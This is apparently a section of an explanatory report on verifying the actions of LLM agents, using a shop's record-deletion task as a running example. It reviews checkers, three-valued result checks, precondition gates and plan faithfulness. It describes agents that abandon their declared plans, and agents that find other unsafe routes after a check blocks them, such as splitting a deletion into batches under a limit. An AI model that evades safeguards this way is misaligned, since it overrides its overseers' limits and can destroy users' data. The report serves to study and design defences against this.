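However, these final verdicts understate the checker's value because they leave out mistakes that the agent corrected after an earlier rejection. The checker sent 28 tasks back at least once, and six of these eventually succeeded. When Yang and colleagues removed the checker, the success rate over all 108 tasks fell from 26.9% to 23.1%, a loss of four tasks. This is consistent with the six successes after rejection, but could also be partly chance.

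The checker was good at noticing missing or unsaved results, but most of the flawed results it passed contained a wrong value or rested on a misread instruction. Yang and colleagues call this a "common-mode failure". The checker works from the same source as the agent and misreads it in the same way, like the second and third pharmacists who misread the dose of immune globulin. At the shop, a checker that read "delete customer records older than two years" could, like the agent, take it to mean old accounts, find them gone and approve the result.

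Hiding the agent's account of its actions from the checker removes one source of error. In *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use*, Suh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) have a model describe what changed on the screen after each step, without telling it what the step was for. They argue that an observer told that a step was meant to save a file may mistake the agent's belief that it saved the file for proof that it did.

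They also compared their judges with a person's assessment of 19 runs. In nine of the ten runs that visibly failed, the judge relying on these descriptions found the step that went wrong or one close to it. It found none of the six failures that happened inside a script, where the screen showed nothing. A second judge, which inspected the machine's files, correctly judged whether the run had succeeded in 16 of the 19 cases, and its three mistakes were all false alarms. In one, it read the mail program's file before the program had saved the change.

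### True, false or unknown

A result check may run before the intended change appears, so it needs an answer other than success or failure. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) proposes a check with three possible answers. "True" means the change is there, "false" means it isn't, and "unknown" means it is too soon to tell.

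Suppose the shop's agent deletes customer records in batches with the command "delete the 1,000 oldest", and the connection fails before a reply arrives. If the agent assumes the batch failed and sends the command again, it may delete the next 1,000 records. It should first look for the 1,000 it meant to delete. If they are gone, it continues. If they are all still there, it can send the command again, but if the database may be showing an old copy, it should wait and check once more before doing so. Numbering each batch adds protection, because the server can ignore a number it has already processed.

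The check has to cover the whole intended effect. After a partial failure, an invoice may exist in the database but have no amount, so a check that only tests whether the invoice exists will wrongly return "true".

Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues tested the method in a simulation with two tasks and 25 runs per setting. In one task, the agent had to activate a customer's account and send exactly one welcome message. In the other, it had to record an invoice. When faults were most frequent, the share of runs with a repeated action fell from 72% to 20% in the first task and from 76% to 20% in the second. Success in the first task rose from 64% to 100%.

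The comparison somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because the researchers had told the baseline agent to retry without checking first. The highest setting also gave each call a 35% chance of timing out, which would be extraordinary in a working system. But even at 5%, the baseline agent repeated an action in 20% and 32% of runs, while the checking agent did so in none.

In a separate test, an agent that checked but never retried did at least as well as one that did both. It succeeded in about 80% of runs, compared with 72%, and repeated actions in 20%, compared with 28%. The benefit therefore seems to come mainly from checking before acting again.

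### When one step late is too late

Suh and colleagues argue that most result checks are unnecessary if every action has a precondition gate. Whoever writes a step assumes the previous one worked. If that step failed, the next step's precondition won't hold, and the gate will catch the error one step late.

Suppose the shop's agent copies old records to an archive, then deletes the originals. An automatic check before the deletion confirms that the archive holds all the records. If the copying failed silently, this check blocks the deletion, so a separate check right after the copying is unnecessary.

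Suh and colleagues name two exceptions. The last action needs its own result check because no other action follows it. Actions that go straight to another program, such as sending mail through a mail service, need a separate safeguard because they leave nothing on the screen for their gate to examine.

The argument also assumes that the next step depends on everything the previous step was supposed to achieve. If the agent's next step after the deletion is to email the owner a summary, the gate will check whether the mail program is open. That check will pass whether the agent deleted 3,000 customers or 12,000.

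Discovering an error late helps less if the step that went wrong can't be undone. In *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, Metere (2026) calls an action reversible if the software running the agent can restore the earlier state by itself from a recent snapshot. Sending an email, making a payment and deleting a file from someone else's server are irreversible by this definition. A failed copy to the archive is reversible, so finding it one step late only causes a delay. Once the deletion is permanent, the next gate can at best prevent further damage. Checks on an irreversible action therefore have to run before it, or inside a transaction that the software can still cancel.

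A late check also has to detect the problem. Suh and colleagues' gate shows a model the screen, the planned step and the reason for it, and blocks the step if the model assigns a high enough probability to "no". They tested it on 24 steps that it should have blocked because, for instance, a document was closed or a dialog box covered the window.

| Model used by the gate | Wrong steps it let through | Correct runs it interrupted |
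|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 17 of 24 | At most 8.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6 of 24 | 9.4% to 25.0%, depending on the setting |

This gate needs the reason for a step as input, unlike the observer that describes the screen afterwards. Without the reason, closing a program so that its file can be edited looks like a mistake. But a stated reason can also make a wrong step look sensible.

### Predicting the effect before acting

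An agent can also predict what an action will do before taking it. *EvoBelief* (2026) uses a separate predictor, which receives the proposed action and may not suggest another. It predicts the outcome and the change that should be observable, and lists any critical unknown. For the shop, the predictor could list whether "older" refers to the account or to the last purchase, and the agent could then ask the owner.

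A good prediction can prevent wasted or harmful attempts. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model repairing a mail server. After training in prediction, the model foresaw that changing only the delivery route would fail, because the server rejects unknown recipients before it checks the route. It changed the recipient setting instead. Before the training, it had assumed the opposite order and ran out of time. This is a single example and does not measure the size of the benefit.

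In *MongoBench* (2026), all four models tested misjudged which records a query would match when it combined several pitfalls. Counting the matching records before deleting them can reveal such a mistake, but a model can silently rewrite the query it passes on, so that the count is for a different query. Ordinary code should therefore send the same query text to both the count and the deletion, much as a power grid's remote unit opens a breaker only if the second message matches the first.

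Predictions become less trustworthy when an agent also uses them to choose its action. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) had an agent play the board game Diplomacy by predicting the results of several possible moves and picking the best. When the agent didn't know its opponents' moves, considering more moves increased its predicted gain but hardly changed its actual gain. The move with the best prediction is often one whose prediction was too optimistic. An agent that compares five ways of cleaning up a database could make the same mistake, so it should get a fresh prediction for the one it chooses.

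### Does the agent do what it said it would?

A restatement protects the user only if the agent then does what it restated. The most common error in the first study for *When Should Users Check?* was a mismatch between the action the agent described and the one it carried out.

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had three models write plans and then carry them out on web, programming and simulated household tasks. A run counted as faithful if it included all the planned steps in order, even with extra steps in between. Depending on the model and the type of task, 12% to 68% of runs were faithful. For plans of more than ten steps, no combination of model and task type exceeded 33%.

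When Oota and colleagues used software that enforced the structure of the plan, success on the household tasks rose from 48% to 92%. This suggests that many of the departures from the plan were probably not improvements, though an agent may have good reasons to abandon a plan, such as finding that a file isn't in the expected location.

Models follow a single stated decision much more reliably. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) had models play poker and state each decision on a labelled line before acting. Their actions contradicted the stated decision in only 0.7% to 1.8% of cases. When Wang instead extracted the decisions from the models' reasoning, the apparent contradiction rate was 22% to 26%, mostly because the method counted moves the models had only considered. A gate that compares stated decisions with actions should therefore require the decision in a fixed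 format.

The two results are consistent if agents lose track of plans over many steps. A user whose agent has promised ten steps should therefore ask for another restatement just before the irreversible step. A restatement won't expose poor judgement, though. In about a third of the mistakes that Wang could analyse for one model, the model estimated its chances well and stated the correct rule, but then announced a decision that broke the rule and acted as announced.

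Dividing work between two agents adds another place for misunderstandings. In *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026), a planning agent and an acting agent each reported its estimate of the task's state. These reports sometimes disagreed, more often when one model was much more capable than the other. Software can compare such reports before each handover and stop the task if they differ.

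### After a refusal

When a check blocks an agent's action, the task remains unfinished. Dantas and colleagues describe a study in which checks blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly because they found other unsafe routes. The reviewers call this the "verifier tax". They rate the certainty of the evidence as very low because it comes from one study, but it is consistent with the experience of the practitioner whose agent tried another approach after several refusals.

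The shop's gate might refuse to delete 12,000 customer records at once because its limit is 5,000. An agent trying to finish the job could then delete them in three batches of 4,000. A limit on the day's total would prevent this, and a better refusal message would include an instruction to stop and ask the owner.

Afoud and Wu propose a fixed number of rejections, after which the agent must give up and report which check failed. In a small pilot with a weak model, agents without checks answered none of ten questions and kept running until they hit an external limit. Agents with checks answered eight and declined the other two. The version with checks also had controls on repeated steps and long texts, which may explain part of the improvement. Giving up on a deletion is usually safe, because the shop can keep its old records for another day.
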